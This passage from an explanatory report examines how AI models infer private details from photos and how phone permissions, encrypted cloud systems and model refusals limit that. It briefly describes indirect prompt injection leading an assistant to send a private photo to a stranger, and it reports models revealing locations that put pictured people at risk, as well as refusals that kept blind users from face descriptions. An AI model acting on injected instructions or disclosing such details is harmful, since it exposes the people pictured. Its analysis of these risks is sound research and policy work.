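GPT-5's low score doesn't reliably measure its ability, because it refused about half of the questions and the benchmark counts refusals as failures. According to the paper's abstract, the main result is that 60 per cent of widely used models reason about individuals with "up to 80%" accuracy. This understates the scores, since 11 of the 18 models in the full table scored above 0.8.

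The second Qwen model has 4 billion parameters and scored almost as well as the one with 32 billion. An app developer would therefore not need a large model to link photos, and might be able to run a small one on the user's phone.

*MultiPriv* traces the risk mainly to reasoning, partly because models scored lower at detecting private details than at reasoning. But the overall detection score includes how accurately a model can draw a box around a face or a card number. Someone building a profile doesn't need that skill, and the models were bad at it, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks.

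Linking photos is also easier in this benchmark than on a real phone because the researchers gave each invented person clear identifiers and made sure the links existed. A real library contains thousands of irrelevant pictures, many of them of other people. The *MultiPriv* conference abstract therefore limits its claim to "our controlled benchmark". Priva-See used real libraries but only a few photos from each, so neither study measures what a current model could piece together from everything on someone's phone.

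### What pickers and permissions withhold

Phone makers have reduced how many photos an app needs to see. Early versions of the iPhone's photo permission gave an app access to all of the user's photos or none. Open Radar's bug report *Access to photo library exposes location data of complete library* (2017) describes how a camera app that only needed to save new pictures could therefore also read where the user had taken all the old ones. Apple then let users choose between sharing selected photos, sharing all of them or refusing, according to MacRumors' *iOS 14 Privacy* (2020).

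Android 14 added a similar option in 2023. An app can read only the photos the user selects, and its access eventually expires. According to the Android Developers Blog (2023), Android reports the permission as granted to an app that has not adapted to the option, even though the app can't see most of the library. But an app that had full access under Android 13 keeps it when the phone upgrades, so users have to change the setting themselves, according to the Android Developers guide *Permitir acesso parcial a fotos e vídeos*.

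An app that uses a photo picker usually doesn't need permission to read the photo library. The operating system displays the library in its own window, the user chooses a photo, and the app receives only that photo. Apple told developers that most apps do not need to ask for library access, because a picker is enough for a profile picture or a photo in a message. A reply in the Apple developer forum thread *PHPickerViewController in limited library mode* explains that choosing a photo this way does not add it to the photos the app may read later.

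Google introduced its picker with Android 13 and made it available on much older versions too. Under Google's store policy, which became fully binding in May 2025, apps built for Android 13 or later may request broad access to photos only if a picker is not enough for their main function. Gallery apps can still qualify. In *Prioritize media privacy with Android Photo Picker and build user trust*, Van Maaren and Aliabadi Walker (2025) explicitly present this as data minimisation.

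The coordinates stored in photos have separate controls, which differ between the two systems.

| Type of access | Photos the app can read | Coordinates on iPhone | Coordinates on Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full library | All, including new ones | Included | Included if the app has the photo-location permission |
| Selected photos | Those the user has selected | Included | Included if the app has the photo-location permission |
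| Picker | Those chosen on that occasion | Included unless the user leaves them out | Removed unless the user agrees to include them |

Android's photo-location permission is less of a safeguard than it sounds, because users may never see a separate question about location. Sharkey explains in *Redact location Exif tags when no permission* that the system removes location tags from photos when an app lacks the permission, unless the app created the photos. Android Developers advise app makers to request this permission together with access to photos, so that people don't see several dialogs. Source code hosted by the e Foundation, which develops a version of Android, also lists both permissions in the same group.

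The picker offers a clearer choice about sharing location. It used to remove coordinates from every photo, which caused problems for apps that had a legitimate use for them. Since August 2026, an app can request the coordinates, and the user then sees the prompt "Include location info?" Android Authority's *Google is giving you more control over your shared photo location data* (2026) reports that the phone saves the answer for each app and that the user can change it later. Snapseed, a photo editor, was the first app to adopt the feature, according to Android Authority's *This fan-favorite image editor is the first app* (2026).

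### What a single selected photo still reveals

With a photo picker, Priva-See could not have searched the library for screenshots and private folders, or found the user's home by counting coordinates. Suppose 30 of a user's 3,000 photos reveal something they want to keep private. If the user picks 10 photos at random, the chance that at least one is revealing is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 per cent. An app with full access can look for all 30. If that access is ongoing, it also covers photos the user takes later. Meta has asked some Facebook users for ongoing access to their camera rolls.

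When people choose which photos to share, they can deliberately leave out an embarrassing screenshot. Radway and colleagues do not compare participants who shared their whole library with those who selected a few photos, so their study cannot show how much protection selection provides in practice.

A photo picker gives the app the whole of each photo the user selects. With the kitchen photo, the app receives the prescription, the school letter and the church tower along with the aubergines, even if the picker removes the coordinates. Limiting access to one photo keeps the app from seeing others that might confirm a guess, but an app that keeps what it receives can build up a collection. Someone who picks one photo a week has shared 52 after a year, and withdrawing permission does not delete copies from the developer's server.

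Cropping inside the picker would help with the single photo. Android Authority found code for this feature in a test version of Android (*Google may finally fix a major frustration with Android's Photo Picker*, 2026). If Google releases it, a user could crop out the fridge before the app receives the picture, but only if they noticed the letter.

### Whether permission prompts should warn about inferences

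Before and after using Priva-See, participants rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media app access to their data. Comfort fell for every type of data, and most for the camera roll. The published coefficient for photos is −1.132 on a logarithmic scale, so for a participant with average ratings of the inferences, the odds of reporting a higher level of comfort fell by about 68 per cent (e^(−1.132) ≈ 0.32). If that participant had a 50 per cent chance of being at least somewhat comfortable beforehand, they would have a 24 per cent chance afterwards. The odds fell by 40 per cent for contacts, where comfort had been low from the start.

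In response to a final question, 52 per cent of participants said they would change how they grant permissions, and 28 per cent said they would not. These are only intentions, stated shortly after the app showed people what it had inferred. The study had no comparison group, and participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. About half of the eligible recruits did not agree to take part, although those who did had typical scores on a standard measure of privacy concern.

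Radway and colleagues propose that every permission prompt explain why the app wants the data and what others could infer from it. For example, a location prompt could warn that the app can probably work out where the user lives and works. Apple already requires developers to give a reason in the prompt, but the reason usually describes a benefit. Android does not require a reason. Van Maaren and Aliabadi Walker advise developers to explain which photos they need and how they will handle them, but do not mention inferences.

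The proposal addresses a real gap, because a request to "access photos" does not indicate that the app might learn about an illness. But the study did not test such a warning. Participants saw five statements about their own lives, which probably affected them more than a general sentence in a dialog box would. The effect also seems to have come mainly from discomfort with the inferences. Radway and colleagues conclude that comfort fell most when inferences were both accurate and uncomfortable, but for the camera roll their statistics clearly support only the link with discomfort, and their estimate for accuracy is consistent with no effect.

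Developers have little reason to emphasise the risks when they write the warning themselves, and neither Apple nor Google can check what happens to photos on a developer's server. The operating system could add its own text about what photos can reveal, but that text would be equally true of every app, so it would not help users tell a careful developer from a careless one. It would probably be most useful on the prompt for full access, beside a button that opens the picker instead.

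The researchers also suggest a tool that shows people possible inferences from their own data before they grant access, ideally without sending the data anywhere. This is closer to what participants experienced. However, the phone would have to analyse the library, and the tool could reveal a secret to anyone looking at the screen. Some of the inferences would also be wrong, and participants were comfortable with only 27 per cent of extremely inaccurate inferences, compared with 66 per cent of accurate ones.

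No prompt can obtain the consent of the daughter beside the horse, because only the phone's owner sees it. How many photos the app receives and what the developer may do with them matter more for her. Radway and colleagues recommend that AI companies explicitly prohibit using their models for invasive inferences, and that phones record which individual photos an app opens. Apple's current privacy report records only that an app accessed the library. With a more detailed log, the phone's owner could see that a photo editor had been reading old screenshots, but not what the developer inferred from them on its servers.

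## Keeping photos on the device: Apple's photo search and private cloud

A photo picker limits what an app receives, but the phone itself holds every picture. On-device processing runs the model on the user's own phone or computer, so no photo has to leave it. But some tasks need more than a phone can store, such as a worldwide list of landmarks for landmark search or a very large model for a capable assistant. For these tasks, Apple and Google have built systems that let a phone use a server without the company that runs the server seeing the picture.

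### How Enhanced Visual Search finds a landmark

Apple released Enhanced Visual Search with iOS 18 in 2024. It lets people type "Eiffel Tower" into the Photos app and find every picture that shows it, even those without stored coordinates. According to Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos*, the list of landmarks is too big to fit on the phone, so the phone has to query a server. Apple described the method in a technical article in October 2024.

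A model on the phone first checks whether part of a photo might show a landmark. The phone then turns only that part into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and rounds each number to one of 256 levels to keep the request small. Suppose the embedding has just two numbers, 3 and 1, though real ones have many more.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy version, the phone picks a secret number, 101, and hides each value by adding a random multiple of it. The 3 becomes 3 + 7 × 101 = 710, and the 1 becomes 1 + 4 × 101 = 405. The server's list contains the Eiffel Tower as (4, 1) and Blackpool Tower, which looks much like it, as (1, 4). To measure how well each matches the photo, the server multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the results:

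Eiffel Tower: 4 × 710 + 1 × 405 = 3,245

Blackpool Tower: 1 × 710 + 4 × 405 = 2,330

The phone receives both totals and divides each by 101. The remainders are 13 and 7, the same scores the server would have got from the original numbers (4 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 13 and 1 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 7). The Eiffel Tower matches better, and the server has learned neither the embedding nor the scores. An attacker who collected enough messages could break this toy code. Apple uses a much stronger scheme called Brakerski-Fan-Vercauteren, with settings meant to also withstand quantum computers.

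Comparing every request with the whole list would take too long, so Apple divides the list into groups of similar-looking places, called shards. The phone stores the centre of each shard, finds the one closest to the photo's embedding and tells the server to search that shard. The server therefore learns the shard number, which can reveal something about the photo. If one shard holds iron towers, a request for it suggests that the user photographed an iron tower.

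To hide this, Apple has the phone send fake requests along with the real ones, and all of them pass through a relay that another company runs. The relay can see the phone's internet address but cannot read the requests, which it forwards to Apple without the address. *Wally* (2024), the research paper behind the design, explains that the server learns only the approximate number of requests that all users together send to each shard.

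Apple states the strength of this protection as ε = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for each user's photo library. These are the parameters of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what an observer sees:

P(traffic with the library) ≤ e^ε · P(traffic without it) + δ.

With ε = 0.8, the factor e^ε is about 2.2. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a particular person's phone asked about iron towers. If we ignore the tiny δ, the traffic can raise that estimate to at most about 2.2 per cent. An estimate of 50 per cent could rise to at most about 69 per cent.

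The phone decrypts the reply, which may contain several candidate landmarks, and a small local model selects one. The model uses location information stored on the phone, so other pictures taken in Lancashire the same afternoon could make it more likely to select a landmark in Blackpool. The phone then saves the landmark's name in its own data about the photo.

The method avoids the dilemma behind the privacy funnel because the server can do useful work on data it cannot read. This is practical because the task is simple. *Scalable Private Search with Wally* gives a speed of eight million queries in 117 minutes, about 1,140 a second, and even that speed required a design roughly 10,000 times faster than earlier ones. Apple's conference slides give a target of tens of thousands of queries a second.

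### Why an embedding is not anonymous

Sending the embedding unencrypted would not protect the user, even though it is a list of numbers and not a picture. Apple's search works only because the embedding identifies the place, so a server that received 3 and 1 could run the same comparison and read the result itself.

Embeddings also reveal information they weren't designed to reveal, such as the approximate coordinates that Locatelli and colleagues recovered. An eavesdropper could use the same method to look for locations or personal attributes. With enough pairs of photos and embeddings, they could also train an image generator to reconstruct pictures from embeddings. How closely a reconstruction resembled the original would depend on how much detail the encoder kept.

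Making the embedding smaller gives only limited protection, because even 100 numbers, each rounded to 8 bits, can hold 800 bits, while identifying one of 1,024 districts takes 10. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, cite earlier research on leaks from embeddings and conclude that designers should treat embeddings, summaries and inferred facts as private data.

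Sending embeddings offers even less protection with a general assistant, because the embeddings must preserve the writing on the prescription as well as the aubergines in case the user asks about either. Anyone who has both the embeddings and the model can then ask about the prescription.

Apple's search can leave out more because it has one narrow purpose. The phone would send nothing about the medicine in the kitchen photo. The only thing it might send is an embedding of the church tower. The encryption matters because the tower is one of the details that best reveal the address.

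### The setting that was already on

Many iPhone owners first heard of the feature at the end of December 2024, when the developer Jeff Johnson found the setting already enabled on his phone. *Privacy of Photos.app’s Enhanced Visual Search* (2025), a round-up on Michael Tsai's blog, collects early reactions and notes that Apple's website seemed to have only two relevant documents. Pixel Envy's *Apple Photos’ ‘Enhanced Visual Search’ Matches Possible Landmarks Remotely* traces the earliest mention of the setting to a Reddit thread from August.

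Johnson objected that he had never asked for his phone to contact Apple about his photos. The cryptographer Matthew Green praised Apple's work on private services in general, but complained that the setting had appeared over the holidays "when I wasn't paying attention" and sent data about his private photos to the company. Apple says in its privacy notice that the encryption, the fake requests and the relay prevent it from learning what is in anyone's photos. On its support page, it adds that it does not store the request after returning the results or use it for anything else, and that users can turn the feature off.

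These statements are compatible. The phone did send data derived from private photos, and Apple could not read that data if the system worked as described. The disagreement was about whether a company needs permission to send data it cannot read.

Apple could argue that a prompt would worry people about a negligible risk. It had also published its encryption software for others to examine. But hardly any user can check that the phone encrypts every request correctly, and a programming error could expose the photos of people who never wanted the feature. The setting's description, which 9to5Mac reproduces, begins with "Allow", although Apple had already made the choice for the user. Apple could have asked for permission when someone first searched for a landmark, which would have taken little effort and kept the feature off for people who never use it.

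### When the phone needs a larger model

Matching a landmark takes some multiplication and addition, which a server can do on encrypted data. Running a large language model that way would be far too slow for an assistant, so the server has to decrypt the request. Confidential computing is meant to make this safe by using servers designed so that their operator cannot read the data, and by giving outsiders a way to check this.

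Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in June 2024 and promised that personal data sent to it would be accessible to nobody but the user, "not even to Apple". Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements. Stateless computation means a server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards. No privileged runtime access means Apple's engineers have no special way into a running server. Non-targetability is meant to stop an attacker from steering one person's requests to a compromised machine. The last two requirements are that these promises are enforced by technology, not just company policy, and that outsiders can verify them.

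A phone checks the server through a procedure called attestation. Software reduces the server's programs to short digital fingerprints, which change if anyone alters the programs. A chip in the server signs the fingerprints. The phone compares them with a public log of approved software and sends a request only if they match. It encrypts the request so that only the approved servers can read it, and sends it through a relay like the one for photo search.

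This goes further than many AI companies' promise to business customers not to keep their data. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes a distinction between "zero data retention", where the operator can read a request but does not log it, and "zero operator access", where the operator can't read the request at all.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, traced requests from Apple's software and found that a background program decides which ones go to the cloud, without telling the user. They found no setting that restricts the system to local models. On the version of macOS they examined, generating images and removing objects from photos stayed on the device, while summarising a text went to the cloud. This lack of control matters more for photos with Apple's new Siri, announced in June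 2026. Sullivan (2026), in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, reports that it needs deep access to the user's photos, messages, mail and calendar to carry out errands across apps.

### What outsiders have checked at Apple

Apple publishes the programs that run on PCC servers, some of their source code, and a test environment where researchers can run the same software on a Mac. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher used this environment to find a serious flaw that undermined PCC's privacy guarantees, and that Apple paid a $150,000 reward. The flaw might have gone unnoticed for longer if Apple hadn't published the software, but it also shows that the guarantees depend on a large amount of code being correct.

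Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that phones and Macs follow the published protocol in outline, but found several departures involving the tokens that prove a device is allowed to use the service. Apple issues these tokens with blind signatures, which let it approve a token without being able to tell later whose it was. The servers accepted some "one-time" tokens two to five times and skipped a signature check that appears in the published code. An extra value stored with each token could also reveal which requests came from the same device. Apple limits that risk by giving only the server that handles the request all the pieces needed to link requests.

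The team also found that earlier requests had no effect on later answers. This supports Apple's claim that the system keeps nothing but can't prove it, because a server could store requests without using them in later answers.

Inspection is also limited because Apple does not offer reproducible builds, which would let outsiders compile the source code and get the same program that runs on the servers. Outsiders can confirm which program a server runs, but not that it was built from the code they read. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) adds that Apple may, in some circumstances, publish a program up to 90 days after releasing it, and that attestation identifies the approved software without showing what it does with the data. The server has to decrypt a photo to answer a question about it, and an approved program could also use the decrypted photo to improve a model. There is no sign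 that Apple does this, but ruling it out would require analysing the code, the model and every connection through which data can leave.

Since June 2026, Apple has also run PCC in Google's data centres, on processors from Intel and Nvidia. Apple still approves all the software. It keeps a tamper-evident record of every piece of Google hardware in the system. For parts that could leak data, it requires confirmation from at least two independent manufacturers. Sullivan wrote in June that users largely had to trust Apple's word about the arrangement until outsiders could inspect it. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer and promised an updated security guide and research access later in the year.

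InfoQ reports that the systems architect Jonathan Sandhu asked what happens if a government orders Google to hand over data. If the design works, an order to Google alone would achieve little, because Google can't decrypt the requests and Apple devices accept only software that Apple has approved. An order forcing Apple to approve altered software would be more dangerous. The altered software's fingerprint should appear in the public log, but if Apple used the 90-day delay, researchers might have to wait months to see what had changed.

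### Google's Private AI Compute

Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models for features that need more computing power than the phone has, and Google promises that nobody but the user can access the data, not even Google. According to InfoQ (2025), the system uses protected hardware, based on AMD technology, that encrypts a program's memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine.

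At launch, outsiders could verify less about Google's system than about PCC. Google had commissioned *Public Report* (2025) from the security consultancy NCC Group, and a Google technical brief cited this work as confirmation that the design met strict guidelines, while leaving deeper independent checks for later. According to the full report by NCC Group (2025), ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, including 15 on the public summary. They examined the overall architecture and selected parts, such as the relay that hides users' internet addresses. The review was substantial, but it covers the system only as it was in 2025, and Google chose which parts the consultants would see.

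By September 2026 Google had partly closed the gap. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google had published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Devices can check that the software is genuine before they send personal data. The audit is probably the review of Private AI Compute that Trail of Bits, a security firm, lists for the same month.

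Google also announced a lasting memory for the system, which until then had erased everything at the end of a task. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes how this memory would let an assistant remember a user across devices. Google would store it encrypted, with the keys only on the user's devices, and a protected part of the server would decrypt it briefly for each request. Apple already does something similar on a smaller scale. Chung and Badhe note that PCC can keep encrypted working data between the turns of a conversation but can't read it without keys from the user's device.

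If the encryption holds, Google will still be unable to read this memory. But a promise to store nothing is easier to rely on than a promise to store a growing record that nobody else can open. If someone finds a flaw in a system that erases its data, only the requests it is handling at the time are at risk. With a lasting memory, the same flaw could expose what an assistant has learned over years, at least for users whose devices connect before the flaw is fixed.

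Hardware can have such flaws too. In November, The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reported weaknesses that could expose one process's data to another on a cloud machine. Private AI Compute also relies on AMD technology, though that does not mean these flaws affected it.

### Recall and the profile that stays at home

Keeping an image from the provider does not stop a system from inferring things about it. Enhanced Visual Search keeps photos from Apple, but it also infers where the user took them. If a holiday photo has no coordinates, the phone can still work out the location and attach the name of a landmark.

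Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature, takes this much further. It saves snapshots of the screen while people use their computers, extracts the text and builds an index so that they can search for what they have seen. Microsoft says it doesn't use the cloud to store or analyse the snapshots. In 2024 it changed how users opt in to Recall and how Windows isolates the data and controls access to it. Users can exclude particular apps and websites.

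If someone opens the kitchen photo on a computer with Recall switched on, the index may then contain a snapshot of the picture, the name of the medicine as text, and an embedding (also called a vector) that helps find similar content. None of this has gone to Microsoft, but a partner who can unlock the computer could search for the medicine and find it in seconds, along with related e-mails and web pages. A snapshot can also capture a photo that a friend sent in a chat, and the friend has no say in it.

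Chung and Badhe discuss who is most exposed. Survivors of domestic abuse may share a device with the person they fear. An employer may manage a worker's computer and read its logs. Courts or border officials may force journalists, doctors or lawyers to unlock a device. For all of them, a searchable history is more dangerous than the same information scattered across hundreds of files, even if the model ran locally.

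Deletion is also harder, because the snapshot, the extracted text, the vector and any summary are separate records. Chung and Badhe propose a test in which an auditor deletes an item and counts how many of its traces are gone. If a photo has left five traces and deletion removes only the snapshot and the text, the score is two out of five. They haven't run the test on any product.

Two Google researchers compared the public documentation of Recall, PCC, Apple's on-device text model and Google's Gemini Nano for Android, but left out Private AI Compute. All four systems reached only level 1 on a scale from 0 to 3 for limits on inference. The documents describe who may access the data, but not which conclusions a model should avoid drawing in a given task. Because the ratings are based on what companies document, they may miss protections that exist in practice.

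Information in an on-device index can still reach outsiders if an assistant acts on it. Sullivan describes the risk of indirect prompt injection, in which a web page or e-mail contains hidden instructions that the model treats as the user's. An assistant that can search private photos and send messages might then send a photo to a stranger. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the assistant has legitimate access to both the photos and the messaging.

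A device could infer less by looking for landmarks only when the user searches for one, discarding extracted text after answering a question, or leaving medical documents out of the index. But each restriction makes the search less useful, and people turn on Recall because they want to find things they did not think to save.

### What private processing costs

Local models are weaker because a phone has limited memory. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter. The largest model behind the new Siri reportedly derives from a version of Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters, which would need about 600 GB at the same precision. Running a model on thousands of photos also uses energy, so a phone has to drain its battery or wait until it is charging. Weaker models affect privacy tools too. VeilLens was less thorough when an open model on local hardware replaced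 GPT-5.

Apple's private cloud was also behind its rivals when Dittmar and colleagues tested it between December 2025 and March 2026. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an advantage of 16.7 to 22.8 per cent, depending on how they prompted Apple's model. The gap may be due to the smaller size of Apple's model rather than the protected servers it ran on. In June 2026 Apple announced new models built with Gemini technology, so the gap has probably narrowed. Dittmar and colleagues tested only text, so their results do not show how well the private cloud interprets photos.

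The protections that stop a provider from profiling its users also make it harder to catch people who misuse the service. If a stalker uploads pictures of the same woman every day and asks where she lives, an ordinary assistant's provider can link the requests to an account, notice the pattern and close the account. Apple is supposed to keep no record of the pictures on its servers and to have no way of telling that the same person sent them.

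Each request carries an encrypted copy of a longer-lasting token, which Apple could block if it detected abuse, but Apple had not put this blocking into use when Dittmar and colleagues examined the system. Apple did limit each longer-lasting token to about 1,000 requests a day, and heavy use could disable the token for one or two months. Limits like these stop someone from running a business on Apple's servers, but a stalker may need only a few requests.

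Some services have moved towards more monitoring. According to InfoQ, Amazon's Bedrock previously kept no customer data but introduced mandatory 30-day retention for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A provider that keeps no records has to prevent misuse while the model is answering, either by running filters alongside the model or by training it to refuse.

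## Refusing to name people and places: GPT-4V and later assistants

A provider that can see every uploaded photo can still limit what its assistant tells users about them. If someone finds a stranger's picture online and asks who she is or where she lives, the assistant can decline or answer only in part. In privacy funnel terms, the release Z is now the model's answer instead of the image.

### What GPT-4V refused

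In September 2023 OpenAI made GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, broadly available. Its safety report for the release, *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), describes how OpenAI trained the model to refuse to identify people or judge sensitive traits such as age and race. The model was also supposed to refuse "ungrounded inferences", conclusions that neither the image nor the prompt supports.

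OpenAI asked the model to identify celebrities and politicians in photos, as well as employees, who served as examples of less public people. The model refused more than 98 per cent of these requests, and OpenAI reports that the model's accuracy at naming people fell to zero. The model also refused every request for an ungrounded inference, such as a question about someone's personality type. These internal tests do not show how the model would have responded to a determined user.

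The rule on ungrounded inferences, such as judging from a portrait whether someone is dangerous, was mainly a defence against stereotypes. When testers asked an early version to advise a woman in a picture, it talked about her body weight. But many incidental inferences are well grounded. The prescription in the kitchen photo suggests epilepsy, so a model could follow the rule and still name the illness.

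OpenAI was less worried about places. It acknowledged that geolocation could expose people who do not want to be found, but considered this less likely because the model usually could not identify anything more precise than the city. However, in *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*, Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4V to work through one geographic level after another, and it placed 24 per cent of the photos in a standard test set within 1 km. OpenAI's statement was still true of most photos, but a one-in-four chance of finding the right neighbourhood is a serious risk. By April 2025, when o3 became popular for locating photos, OpenAI was describing the ability as useful.

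### How providers build the limits

Most refusals come from training. OpenAI hired outside experts to provoke bad answers from GPT-4V, had people review the resulting prompts, and trained the model to answer them with a brief apology. *Safe-LLaVA* (2026) offers a dataset and benchmark for teaching open models to protect biometric information in a similar way. This training changes what a model tends to say but doesn't necessarily remove the underlying ability.

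Training also does not fully control how the model refuses. OpenAI wanted short refusals, but after training only half of GPT-4V's refusals to make ungrounded inferences were short enough, up from 7.5 per cent. A long refusal could itself reveal information, for example by explaining which clues make a location sensitive.

A developer can also write system instructions, which the model receives before the user's first message, such as a rule never to give a location more precise than a city. Developers can change such a rule in minutes, but they rely on the model to interpret it correctly.

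Filters are separate programs that check a request before the model answers it, or the answer before the user sees it. OpenAI used software to read any text in images uploaded to GPT-4V, because users could otherwise avoid the text filter by putting a forbidden request in a picture. *GeoSAFE* (2025) presents a filter for unsafe location requests. In a test on text prompts, the filter let through 4.6 per cent of the unsafe requests and blocked 0.4 per cent of the safe ones.

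Even error rates this low can inconvenience many innocent users. Suppose one location request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, the filter would block about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 400 harmless ones, so about four in five blocked requests would be harmless. A text filter also has little information to use when the whole request is "Where is this?", because the words are the same whether the photo shows the Eiffel Tower or somebody's bedroom.

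### What refusals cost blind users

People often ask who or what is in a picture, and some have no other way to find out. In March 2023 OpenAI began a pilot with Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for blind and partially sighted people. Users photographed something with their phone, and GPT-4V described it. The pilot started with nearly 200 testers. By September it had 16,000, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

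Testers repeatedly asked the app to describe faces, including their own and those of people they met or saw in social media posts. Refusals meant to protect the person in the photo withheld from blind users information that sighted people get by looking around or in a mirror.

OpenAI decided to let the Be My Eyes app describe faces without naming anyone. The app could tell a user that a woman with short grey hair was smiling at them, but not that she was their sister. OpenAI said it hoped to someday find a way to let blind people identify others, and left open whether its rules should give blind people special treatment.

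Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reported in July 2023 that OpenAI also feared legal trouble in places that require consent to use biometric data. Mistakes were another concern. One tester said the model had "very confidently" described an item that was not on a menu, and misidentifying a person could do more harm than that.

The strongest argument for the restriction is that a model could name people the user has never met, which a sighted person can't do by looking at them. A compromise would be to let the app recognise only friends and relatives who have agreed to it, ideally by comparing faces on the user's own phone. That would give blind users much of what they asked for without making the app a tool for identifying strangers.

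### What the published rules cover

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban facial recognition databases built without consent and real-time biometric identification in public spaces. They also ban classifying people by their traits or biometric data, which includes inferring sensitive attributes. A more general rule forbids profiling or monitoring people, or collecting their private information, without authorisation.

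None of these rules specifically mentions working out where a photo was taken, so whether the policy allows it depends on the user's purpose. A stalker who did it would break the rules on privacy and harassment, but someone trying to find out where their grandparents married would not. The policy also doesn't explicitly ban asking who appears in a single photo, although GPT-4V refused to name even celebrities.

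According to Anthropic's developer guide, nobody may use Claude to name people in images, and the model refuses to do so. The guide makes no exception for public figures. Its list of limitations doesn't mention locations.

Usage policies set out what people may do, and a company can enforce them by closing accounts, but they don't determine how a model answers a particular question. When researchers tested Claude alongside models from OpenAI and Google, it was much more cautious about naming places than its guide suggests.

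### Keeping an answer to an agreed level of detail

An assistant could name only the country where a photo was taken, instead of giving an exact address or refusing to answer. Mendes and colleagues built GPTGeoChat to test whether a second model could enforce such a limit. They bought 1,000 stock photos that resembled social media pictures and paid people to question GPT-4V about where each one was taken. After each of GPT-4V's 4,072 replies, the questioner recorded how much it had revealed so far, on a scale of five levels: country, city, neighbourhood, name of the exact place, and coordinates.

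In one conversation, GPT-4V inferred from English signs and dollar prices that a photo was taken in the United States. When asked about the menu on a food truck, it named New Orleans based on the telephone area code 504. If the photo's owner had agreed to reveal only the country, the filter should have allowed the first reply and blocked the second.

The researchers compared general models that received only instructions with versions of LLaVA that they had trained for the task. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of revealing replies that the filter catches (recall, R) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision, P):

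F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A perfect filter scores 1. GPT-4V with instructions and the trained versions of LLaVA scored roughly 0.8 at the country, city and neighbourhood levels. The trained versions were 10 to 15 per cent better at catching the name of a restaurant or building. Most of the open models given only instructions did little better than random guessing. For coordinates, a simple search for number patterns scored 0.78, slightly above GPT-4V's 0.76.

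A filter that scores 0.8 on single replies can still protect a whole conversation poorly. If a filter catches 80 per cent of revealing replies and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it catches all three in a conversation is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. Mendes and colleagues therefore also counted how many conversations leaked too much and how many lost information that the filter should have allowed. The trained filters did well on both counts, while most others either leaked a lot or blocked too much.

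The researchers then set the filters to reveal only the country and entered any location details in the replies that got through into a map search service. Even with GPT-4V, the best filter, this located 3 per cent of the photos to within 20 km. That risk may be acceptable for one holiday picture, but on a platform with a million photos it would expose 30,000.

GPTGeoChat needed a separate filter for each of the five levels, because a single model for all five performed poorly in early experiments. In the study, GPT-4V also sometimes gave a location when nobody had asked for one, so a filter would have to check answers to harmless questions too.

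In GPTGeoChat, an administrator or the photo's owner sets the limit. *Specify Privacy Yourself* (2025) tested whether models follow privacy preferences that people state for themselves. This approach suits someone who uploads a photo of their own kitchen and asks the assistant not to comment on anyone's health. It is much less useful to a person whose picture is uploaded by a stranger, who has no reason to pass on that person's wishes. The photo's owner could store a preference in its metadata, but large social networks would strip it.

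### Whether models can judge from the picture

If nobody states a preference, the model has to judge from the picture how much to reveal. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,200 photos in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*. Contextual integrity is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. A tourist posing in front of a landmark probably wants people to recognise it, but a parent photographing a child in the garden probably doesn't mean to reveal the address.

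Annotators answered seven questions about each photo, such as whether a face was visible and whether the photographer meant to show the location. In the last question, they chose how much a model should reveal: the exact place, only the city or country, or neither. On a sample of photos that two people annotated, agreement on this question was high (0.83, where 1 is perfect).

The researchers then asked 14 models where the photos were taken. The best, o3, gave the appropriate level of detail for 49.7 per cent of the photos, compared with 33.3 per cent for random choice. The table shows the kinds of mistakes four of the models made. The first three columns of results are for a simple question, and the last is for a conversation that narrowed down the location step by step.

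| Model | Revealed too much | Revealed too little | Gave a location when it should have declined | Same, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 7.1% | 83.5% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 6.9% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| o3 | 38.9% | 11.4% | 72.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 39.2% | 20.4% | 37.7% |

All four models chose the right level for 45 to 50 per cent of the photos, but Claude made the opposite mistakes from the others. It protected people much better and was often unhelpful about places that were safe to name. Neither approach shows good judgement, and a company that looked only at the overall score would miss the difference.

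GPT-5's results also suggest that OpenAI's training treated people and places differently. The model refused about half of *MultiPriv*'s reasoning questions about individuals, but readily worked out where photos that included people were taken, even though an address can be more dangerous than a name for someone avoiding a stalker.

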